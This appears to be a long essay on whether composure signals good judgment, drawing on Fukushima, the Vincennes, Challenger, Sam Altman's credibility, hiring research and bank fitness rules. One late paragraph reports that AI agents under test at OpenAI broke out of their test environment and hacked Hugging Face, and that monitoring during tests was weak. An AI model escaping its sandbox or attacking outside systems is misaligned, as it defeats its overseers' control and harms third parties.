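Masao Yoshida, who ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, at first seems a good example of an agitated person who decided well. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out most of its power. *Meltdown* (Funabashi, 2021) describes four soaked operators running back into a control room, shouting that seawater was pouring into the turbine building. Their colleagues had never imagined that a tsunami could reach it. The operators were plainly agitated, but their reports were accurate.

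By the next afternoon, the plant had run out of fresh water to cool reactor 1. Seawater could ruin the reactor, but *The Decision to Inject Seawater Which Would Lead to the Decommissioning*, by the plant's owner, TEPCO, states that there was no other choice. TEPCO's president had approved Yoshida's preparations. Pumping started at 7:04 p.m., according to *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, a May 2011 news report. Soon afterwards, a TEPCO official at the prime minister's office told Yoshida to stop because the government was still discussing the matter, and headquarters agreed.

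Yoshida told his workers to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered them to stop pumping, according to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011). He later said that he gave the real instruction quietly and the false one loudly, so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. Until Yoshida told the company the truth in late May, TEPCO continued to say that the pumping had paused.

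Yoshida's decision to keep pumping was sound given what he knew. The reactor needed water, nobody in Tokyo had offered a better way to cool it, and he could not be sure of restarting the pumps. Later studies found that much of the water leaked into other pipes, which he could not have known, so it probably cooled the reactor less than he had hoped. Some people criticised him for acting alone, and they had a point, because a manager who secretly disobeys orders is dangerous when he is wrong.

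But as far as the record shows, Yoshida was not visibly agitated when he made this decision. He controlled his voice well enough to deceive his superiors. Two days later, when another reactor building exploded, he shouted to headquarters that the situation was serious, as TEPCO's recordings show. An assessor could have judged him composed or alarmed, depending on the day.

Official inquiries mostly blamed TEPCO and its regulators for failing to prepare for a large tsunami, and also criticised confusion in Tokyo. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, describes how the head of the nuclear safety agency could not immediately tell the prime minister where the plant's emergency generators were.

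### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing 290 people.

Captain Will Rogers had some reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft was heading towards his ship and did not answer warnings. A crew member had also picked up a signal associated with F-14s, though it may have come from a military plane still on the ground. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor could not find the flight in the airline schedule, partly because the control room was dark, Bandar Abbas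 and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Near the end of that time, crew members told him the aircraft was diving towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew reported, then and later, with the ship's recordings.

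| | Crew members' reports | Ship's recordings at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Military code linked to F-14s | Civilian code |
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 13,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and was yelling by the end. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He said he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The investigators suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief.

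Rogers seems to have been fairly composed. He had announced that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited until it was about 10. When an officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. So he may have been a calm captain who acted on false reports from an agitated crew.

The investigators found no negligent or culpable conduct, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Iran bore most of the responsibility. Dotterway (1992) argued in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* that the inquiry had overestimated the role of stress and that the main problem was a failure to tell two aircraft apart. The ship's computer had first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed this to 4131. The old number soon appeared on another plane more than 100 miles away, which was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed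 the crew had reported. The official inquiry concluded that the data network had not mixed up the two tracks. But if Dotterway is right, a calm operator who typed the old number could have made the same mistake.

Evidence from a nearby ship, the Sides, also makes it hard to blame agitation alone. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that the ship's captain, David Carlson, saw much of the same information and judged that the aircraft was no threat, because it was climbing, fairly slow and not using radar. Carlson was not in the middle of a gunfight, which must have made it easier to think. But a witness aboard the Sides told the official inquiry that excitement was growing there too, and that people were yelling, correctly, about a commercial aircraft.

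### Did the leader's calm help other people?

A leader's calm may help a group even if it doesn't improve the leader's judgment. Sullenberger's manner probably made it easier for Skiles to keep trying to restart the engines, though nobody can compare the flight with one under a frightened captain. A calm leader can also leave out something important. Sullenberger told everyone to brace for impact but did not mention water, and the flight attendants were surprised to find that the plane had landed in a river.

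At NASA, calm made the danger easier to overlook. After Thiokol changed its recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone in the teleconference disagreed, and nobody spoke. At about five the next morning, colleagues told the director of the NASA center in charge of the boosters that Thiokol's concern had been discussed thoroughly and resolved. Nobody told the officials with the final say over the launch about the concern. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not told them. Kutyna said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

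On the Vincennes, a calmer crew might have helped Rogers. The petty officer repeated his warnings in every gap on the internal voice circuit, which was already crowded. But on the Sides, crew members who had recognised the airliner's civilian signal did not get through to Carlson in time. He later said he might have called Rogers if they had come forward. Both captains needed someone to read them the altitude and signal code from a screen, in whatever tone of voice.

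### Minutes and months

Sullenberger and Rogers each had less than four minutes to decide. Thiokol's engineers met at about 2:30 p.m., the company faxed its approval a little over nine hours later, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Composure probably matters more when people have only minutes to decide.

In a fast emergency, people have to use what they already know because they can't commission a test or consult an outside expert. The loss of working memory that experimenters have found under stress could then be disastrous. Someone who stays composed because of long practice has an advantage.

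When people have days or months to approve something, they can ask for more data and have others check their reasoning. The pressure comes from schedules, budgets and customers, and rarely makes anyone shout. People can also get used to danger. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the booster joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. O-ring damage had led to a launch restriction, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row before Challenger.

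Someone can decide well in an emergency but badly when there is more time. In 2008, Yoshida headed the TEPCO department that dealt with an internal estimate that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could hit Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO asked for further study and did not build higher defences. In an emergency three years later, Yoshida made a better decision within minutes than he and his colleagues had made with months to think.

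Decisions made with more time can also create the emergency. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how Rogers pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters and received permission to fire a minute before they turned towards him. If he had stayed away, he might never have had to identify an airliner during a battle.

Releasing an AI model is usually more like approving a shuttle launch than landing a plane on a river. The company chooses the date, has test results to examine, and can postpone. Its staff may have worrying data that fall short of proof, while customers and competitors give its managers reasons to hurry. The comparison isn't exact, because a company can release a model to a few users first and can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, though it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Some AI emergencies would require fast decisions, for example if attackers were using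 a model to break into a hospital's computers. Composure under pressure would help the person responding to such an attack, but it is a much weaker guide to who should approve a release.

For slow decisions, a company can also set limits before anyone is under pressure. Gene Thomas, Challenger's launch director, told the Presidential Commission that he would have expected the written launch criteria to include a 53°F limit. He said NASA would not have launched if it had had that information. Boisjoly would then not have needed to persuade anyone that night.

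## How have legislators, boards and courts judged the leaders of AI companies?

American law sets few safety limits for AI companies in advance, so a lot depends on the people who run them. The fullest record concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since 2023, members of Congress, his own board, two investigative reporters and a federal jury have had reason to ask whether to believe him. He denies being dishonest, and several of his accusers now run competing companies.

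### The 2023 Senate hearing

On 15 May 2023, about 60 members of the House of Representatives had dinner with Altman and questioned him for more than two hours. Afterwards, Representative Anna Eshoo called him "so forthcoming" and said there was nothing "menacing" about him, Axios reported.

The next day Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part, according to *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023). Senator Cory Booker called him "Sam" but used the other witnesses' last names. One of those witnesses, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI hype, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent, physically", in a way that television didn't convey.

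Senator John Kennedy had struggled to follow an answer from IBM's Christina Montgomery, and he brightened when Altman quickly listed some proposals. Kennedy asked whether Altman might run a new agency to regulate AI, and Altman said he loved his current job. According to Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* (2023), Altman was also asked whether he thought he was qualified to oversee such an agency.

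Altman was relaxed as he talked about frightening things. Lawmakers may have taken his ease as a sign of competence and his stated fear as a sign that he cared about others. If so, the two together would have been more persuasive than either alone.

The senators had more than Altman's manner to judge. He proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most powerful AI models. He also wanted models to pass safety tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Chief executives seldom ask for regulation, and people reasonably give more credit to a request that seems to go against the speaker's interests.

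But licensing could also help OpenAI by making it harder for smaller competitors to enter. Marcus warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Blumenthal also worried about rules that help big companies grow, though he counted Altman among the "responsible good guys". Montgomery opposed a new agency. She spoke less fluently than Altman, but that had no bearing on whose plan was better.

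Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the dinner where Altman had demonstrated ChatGPT. She said it had let the head of a company facing regulation present "a magic show to the regulators," and that politicians "must resist the urge to be impressed."

### What happened to the licensing proposal

Altman's licensing proposal was specific enough to compare with what he said later. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, notes that he hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. She adds that the 2025 hearing was about competition with China, which may explain part of the difference. The senators were again mostly deferential.

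By June 2026, Altman was urging Congress to reject proposals that would require companies to get federal approval before releasing a model, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted the government to spend more on testing models and to hire experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons. The following month he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (PYMNTS, 2026). So he still favored some regulation, but he now opposed letting the government block a model's release, which had been the main purpose of a license.

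Altman may have been sincere in 2023 and later changed his mind for good reasons. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, discussed the change with their editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Farrow reported Altman's explanation that he had adapted to changing circumstances. Remnick suggested that new research might have made Altman less alarmed. Marantz answered that Altman had not argued this, but had redefined alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in people's interests. Altman once wrote about it as a threat to humanity's survival, but later compared it to social media algorithms that tempt people to waste time.

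If Altman had learned something reassuring, he could say what it was, and researchers could check it. Whether or not he had, senators who relied on his sincerity in 2023 would have poorly predicted which laws he would support three years later.

### The board's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

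One of the others, Helen Toner, gave her reasons the following May (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also alleged that he lied to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic's. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

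According to Toner, Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when the directors raised a concern. If she is right, a director would have had little reason to doubt any one explanation, and the problem appeared only when the directors considered many of them together. The directors then had to persuade hundreds of employees within a few days, but they published almost no examples. Farrow thinks they handled it badly, and he reports that their lack of openness helped Altman tell investors that the board had fired him over something insubstantial.

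The great majority of OpenAI's employees signed a letter asking for Altman's return. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had first taken his concerns to Toner, said he regretted his part in the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the result of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had acted within their powers, but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

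The employees' letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because many signers owned equity in OpenAI and stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The silence of former employees was also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's exit agreements said they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it.

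### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, The New Yorker published Farrow and Marantz's 16,000-word article on whether people could trust Altman. They had interviewed him repeatedly and spoken to more than 100 people close to him. They also described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos' contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

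Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence. Some of the examples are trivial, such as colleagues remembering that Altman claimed to be a champion ping-pong player and then played badly. Altman says the claim was probably a joke. Others are more serious, including allegations that he misled directors and executives about a product's safety-testing requirements. In one case, Altman accused Amodei and his sister, who also worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him, and named another executive as his source. They called in the executive, who denied saying it, and Altman then denied naming the executive, according to someone who was there.

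Marantz describes Altman's manner as low-key and thoughtful, and says someone once called him "the Michael Jordan of listening". Remnick remembered his 2023 interview with Altman as "like interviewing a cloud". Farrow thinks Altman hates conflict, tells people what they want to hear, and often believes it as he says it, but he did not come away seeing him as a villain. Altman said he had had problems with pleasing people and had changed over time.

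If Farrow is right, the senators who thought Altman meant what he said in 2023 may have been correct. But they would have learned little from his sincerity, because he could have been just as sincere the next day with someone who wanted the opposite. They would have learned more by comparing what he told different people.

Farrow and Marantz also spent months looking into lurid rumors about Altman's private life, which many people in the industry repeated as common knowledge, and found no evidence for them. Farrow said that rivals, including intermediaries for Elon Musk, were spreading the rumors. An accusation that dozens of people repeat may have only one source, which is a reason to be cautious about the claims that Altman lies, too, and to give more weight to memos written at the time than to what people say now.

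### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business that enriched its leaders. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to order the defendants to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit, that he had wanted to control a for-profit version himself, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company.

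The trial in *Musk v. Altman* began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case depended on "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

Jurors in the OpenAI trial who trusted composure would have preferred Altman to Musk. Musk testified that he never loses his temper, then raised his voice at OpenAI's lawyer, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Altman seemed jittery at first but soon settled down and discussed the evidence rather calmly for about four hours, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). The comparison isn't fair, though, because Musk was on the stand for three days and faced harsher questioning. OpenAI's lawyer also showed the jury documents that contradicted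 Musk's testimony, and these gave jurors a much better reason to doubt him than his temper did.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to show that Altman could not be believed. While questioning him, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to people, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. When a lawyer asked Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, whether by the autumn of 2023 she had thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." The Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

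Other witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the dismissal, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them. OpenAI's lawyers called the attack on Altman "character assassination".

Achiam and Murati could both be right, because an executive can be honest with one colleague and mislead another. Witnesses on both sides also had reasons to be partial. Achiam and Taylor held positions at OpenAI, while Musk, Sutskever and Murati had all started AI companies of their own.

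Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). An honest executive and a practised liar would probably both give that answer, so it is weak evidence about his honesty. Altman also admitted that he had not always told the truth in his life, but almost anyone would have to admit that.

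Molo got further with a factual question about Altman's financial interest in OpenAI. In 2023, Altman had told the Senate that he had no equity in the company. In court, he confirmed that he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup program he used to run. Molo suggested that he had misled the senators. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake, and his lawyers complained in a court filing of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. How misleading his statement was depends on how large the indirect stake was and how the senators understood him. A form asking for both direct and indirect holdings would have reduced the ambiguity.

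The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman was honest, so the verdict does not settle whether his former colleagues were right about him.

Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, thinks the verdict was about more than timing. In The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), she argues that the question of timing largely overlapped with the rest of the case, because both depended on showing that Musk had known for years that OpenAI would need billions of dollars and had pushed for a for-profit company himself. This is a fair point about Musk's version of OpenAI's history, but what Musk knew has no bearing on whether Altman was candid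 with his board in 2023.

### Leaders who sound alarmed

In 2023, Altman's warnings about AI made him seem candid. Marantz now describes the same warnings as a "very good sales pitch". He says the public was tired of boastful technology executives and many of the best AI researchers were frightened, so Altman could recruit those researchers by saying he was frightened too. Marcus, who had praised Altman's visible sincerity, also changed his mind. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he wrote that he would not want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive attack, and he urged readers to look at the New Yorker investigation.

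Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has drawn both reactions at once. In May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and said that AI companies had a duty to be honest about it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and suggested that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as one of the good guys.

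Musk faced the same suspicion in court, where he presented himself as a champion of AI safety. OpenAI countered that he had been happy with a for-profit company while he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

All three men could gain from sounding alarmed, but that doesn't make their warnings false. People can check Amodei's forecast about jobs against employment figures, although he said only what "could" happen, and a stated probability would be easier to score. Observers can also look at what a leader gives up for the sake of a warning. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance. President Trump then barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic may have expected its refusal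 to attract customers or recruits elsewhere. Still, losing government business costs much more than giving a worried interview, so the refusal is stronger evidence that its leaders meant what they said.

### Judging by manner and judging by documents

Lawmakers who judged Altman warmly in May 2023 relied heavily on his manner and on a proposal he later stopped supporting. The directors who dismissed him had known him for years and had Sutskever's memo. In Musk's lawsuit, Molo told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman, while Eddy asked them which man the documents and other witnesses supported, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The deciding question was when Musk had known enough to sue, which dated documents could help answer. Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing argument by reminding jurors of a 2020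 tweet in which Musk complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its policies on conflicts of interest and for records of the audit committee that reviews them. It cited reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own money. Altman testified that he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict. Minutes and disclosure notes could show whether he stayed out of this one.

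In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. House Democrats sent OpenAI written questions with a two-week deadline and asked for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). As the minority party, they could not call a hearing themselves, but Speaker Mike Johnson could arrange one. He had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and called the meeting very good and productive.

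OpenAI replied in writing on 31 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats wrote again in October, partly about three safety researchers OpenAI had fired. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared and with whom.

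The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply had left out a warning from two employees. According to The New York Times, the employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The lawmakers could spot the omission because they could compare OpenAI's written answer with another account.

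## How do employers, banks and nuclear regulators test whether a person is fit for a post?

Members of Congress had no set procedure for judging Sam Altman, so each decided what to ask and how to interpret his answers. Employers, bank supervisors and nuclear regulators assess people routinely and have procedures for it. The evidence is best for employers' methods, because psychologists have compared thousands of assessments with how people later performed.

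### What predicts performance at work

Psychologists rate a hiring method by its predictive validity, the correlation between people's scores on it and their later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list average validities for 25 methods and traits. The table shows some of these validities, including two they revised after newer studies appeared.

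| Method or trait | What it involves | Average validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | The same job-related questions and scoring rules for everyone | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | Questions about what the job requires people to know | 0.40 |
| Work sample | Doing part of the job | 0.33 |
| Assessment center | Simulated management tasks that trained assessors score | 0.33 (revised from 0.29) |
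| Integrity test | A questionnaire about honesty and rule-breaking | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness at work | A questionnaire about how careful and organised someone is at work | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability at work | A questionnaire about worry and moods at work | 0.23 |
| Cognitive ability test | Problems that test reasoning | 0.23 (revised from 0.31) |
| Unstructured interview | Whatever the interviewer decides to ask | 0.19 |
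| Emotional stability in general | A questionnaire about worry and moods in life as a whole | 0.09 |
| Job experience | Years in similar work before applying | 0.07 |

Emotional stability, the trait closest to a calm temperament, predicts job performance poorly when it is measured with questions about life in general. It is a much better predictor when the questions are about work, but still only about half as good as a structured interview.

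The best methods are mostly specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues use an old distinction between samples, in which candidates do or describe something like the job, and signs, which are general qualities that should help them do it. Composure is a sign. To get a sample, an assessor could give both executives the data from a failed test of a shutdown mechanism and an hour to decide what to do.

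Employers can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a combination of six, including structured interviews, integrity tests and cognitive ability tests, would have a validity of 0.61.

The validity of structured interviews varies widely around the average, from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80 percent of settings. Some of this variation probably comes from how well employers design the interviews, so a badly designed structured interview may be no better than an ordinary conversation.

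The figures are also estimates, because researchers adjust the correlations they observe. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which makes any hiring method look less accurate than it is. One of the two meta-analyses behind the figure for structured interviews found an average correlation of 0.36. Sackett and colleagues assumed that two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60 and divided 0.36 by the square root of 0.60, which gives 0.46.

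That meta-analysis had given 0.70. Its researchers had also corrected for range restriction, assuming that employers in most of the studies had hired only 5 percent of applicants. *Systematic Overcorrection* (2021), the manuscript of Sackett and colleagues' first paper on the subject, rejects this assumption because the same researchers put the hiring rate at about 50 percent in the studies that had data on it. The other meta-analysis gave 0.37, and the weighted average of the two was 0.42.

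Other psychologists dispute these choices. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the resulting ranking flawed and misleading. They object that it mixes figures corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones, and that it compares qualities, such as cognitive ability, with methods, such as interviews, that may partly measure those qualities. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints have nothing to do with their rule of leaving a figure uncorrected when they lack the data to correct it.

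The critics are right that small differences in the ranking mean little, but the dispute hardly affects the choice between structured and unstructured interviews. The older ranking, which used the larger corrections, also put structured interviews (0.51) well ahead of unstructured ones (0.38).

More importantly, these studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings in ordinary jobs, and a supervisor can't rate how someone would have handled a disaster that never happened. Even for honesty, which employers have studied for decades, the evidence is unsettled. Two large meta-analyses of integrity tests found validities of 0.44 and 0.18, and a later attempt to explain the difference failed. The 0.31 in the table is the weighted average of those two values.

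### When an interview makes predictions worse

An unstructured interview has some validity, but it can still lead to worse decisions if it distracts the assessor from better information. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, tested this at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also saw the student's earlier grades, which the researchers told them were the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers then made a second prediction, about a student they had not met, using only the background information.

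Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. Using the earlier grades alone as predictions would have given a correlation of 0.65.

Some of the interviewers spoke with students who secretly began to answer at random halfway through. These interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers. The student looked at the first letters of the last two words of each question and answered yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. The student would say yes to "Do you enjoy hard classes?", because H and C are both in the first half, but no to "Do you enjoy your classes?"

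All of these interviews ran to the end. Interviewers who heard random answers found the interview about as useful as those who heard true answers did, and their predictions were no less accurate. Dana and colleagues use the term "sensemaking" for people's ability to form a coherent impression of someone from almost any answers.

In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews. Afterwards, the researchers told them that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched random answers, 19 thought the answers were real. But these interviews did not make predictions worse, with correlations of 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Earlier grades were a much weaker predictor for this group, so there was less good information for an interview to distract from.

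The first experiment also used only seven semester grades from five students, a small sample for such a large difference. But a natural experiment in Texas supports the same conclusion. In 1979 the legislature made a medical school admit 50 more students, whom the school had at first rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their first year after graduation, these students had done as well as those the school had preferred.

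Dana and colleagues recommend that people who screen candidates stop using unstructured interviews. That may be impractical for a board, which also has to persuade a good candidate to take the job. But an assessor who has a candidate's record could write down her estimate before they meet and then change it only for a reason she can name.

### Bank directors

Governments don't leave the choice of bank directors entirely to banks, because a failed bank can harm people who never chose its managers. Supervisors check that each director is "fit and proper". The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, considers five things:

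- **knowledge and experience**;
- **reputation**, including criminal convictions and past trouble with regulators;
- **conflicts of interest**, such as loans from the bank or family ties to its owners;
- **time**, since EU law limits how many other directorships the leaders of significant banks may hold;
- **collective suitability**, meaning whether the board as a whole has the skills it needs.

The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses candidates for bank posts mostly on written evidence. It has a standard questionnaire and a guide to how it reaches its decisions. Linklaters, a law firm, reports that the ECB revised the questionnaire partly because banks had asked for something simpler. The ECB interviews new chief executives and chairs of the most important banks, and other candidates when their documents raise doubts. It can hold a second interview about a specific concern. Interviews are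 better used to check a candidate's record than to form a general impression. For example, an interviewer might ask why a candidate left a previous bank two weeks before it published its losses.

An annex to the 2021 version of the EU's guidelines lists resistance to stress, which is close to composure, among the skills that banks should consider. It describes this skill as performing consistently under great pressure. Like the "calm" grade that ghSMART gave to candidates for chief executive, the description concerns behavior rather than appearance. The annex does not include a test for the skill.

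These rules are changing. In February 2026, the EU's banking and securities markets authorities began consulting on new guidelines to carry out a 2024 EU directive (EBA, 2026). Draft standards published with the guidelines set out what large banks must include in questionnaires, CVs and their own assessments of candidates (PwC Legal, 2026). Some national supervisors assess directors only after they have started work. Under the drafts, large banks in those countries would have to apply beforehand, according to The Brussels Times' *EU regulators tighten scrutiny on top financial leaders* (2026). This seems sensible, since it is easier to refuse a candidate than to remove a director already in post.

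British regulators consider a person's honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Britain adopted a stricter system partly because of cases like that of Paul Flowers. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities, and since 2017 banks have had to ask for references covering the previous six years. In July 2025, the government and regulators proposed to simplify the system and approve people faster.

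### The chair of the Co-operative Bank

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local councillor, joined the board of Britain's Co-operative Bank in 2009. A source at the regulator told Channel 4 News (2013) that it approved him because of his "extensive corporate, business and local government experience". He became the bank's chair in 2010. Moore (2014) reports in *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time* that Clive Adamson, who led the regulator's three-man panel, approved him after a 90-minute interview.

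In 2013 the bank discovered that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. Project Verde, its plan to buy hundreds of branches from Lloyds Banking Group, had already collapsed. That November, members of Parliament asked Flowers how large the bank's assets were. He guessed about £3 billion, but the true figure was about £47 billion.

Adamson told Parliament's Treasury Committee that approving Flowers had not been a mistake at the time. According to The Herald, he said Flowers had been "much more cogent" in 2010, but that the regulator would not approve him now because it would look for more experience. Adamson may be right. Flowers gave evidence to Parliament after a disaster and under hostile questioning, and outcome bias makes it easy to think his unfitness was always obvious.

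But a candidate can be cogent in an interview without understanding a bank. Channel 4 News pointed out that a committee of politicians had exposed the gaps in Flowers's knowledge in less than an hour. The interview panel could have learned as much in 2010 by giving him the bank's balance sheet and asking what would happen if a tenth of its property loans went bad. "More experience" is also a less precise remedy than it sounds, because years of experience predict performance poorly on average. Flowers had almost no relevant experience, so his case is more extreme than those averages describe, but a knowledge test would have measured what the regulator needed to know.

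Other assessments did no better. City A.M.'s *Crystal Methodist appointed on psychometric tests* reports that psychometric tests had helped Flowers get the job. According to The Herald, Andrew Bailey, another senior regulator, told the committee that he had found Flowers pompous and without a financial background, but that fellow directors considered him effective.

The regulator noticed Flowers's inexperience and tried to make up for it through collective suitability. It required the bank to appoint two deputy chairs with financial experience, Rodney Baker-Bates and David Davies. Both later told the committee that nobody had told them about this requirement. Davies had thought the appointments were Flowers's own idea, and took that as a good sign. City A.M. reports that the bank ignored the two men when they warned that Project Verde was too risky. Directors who are supposed to compensate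 for a weak chair need to know that this is their job, and need some power to do it.

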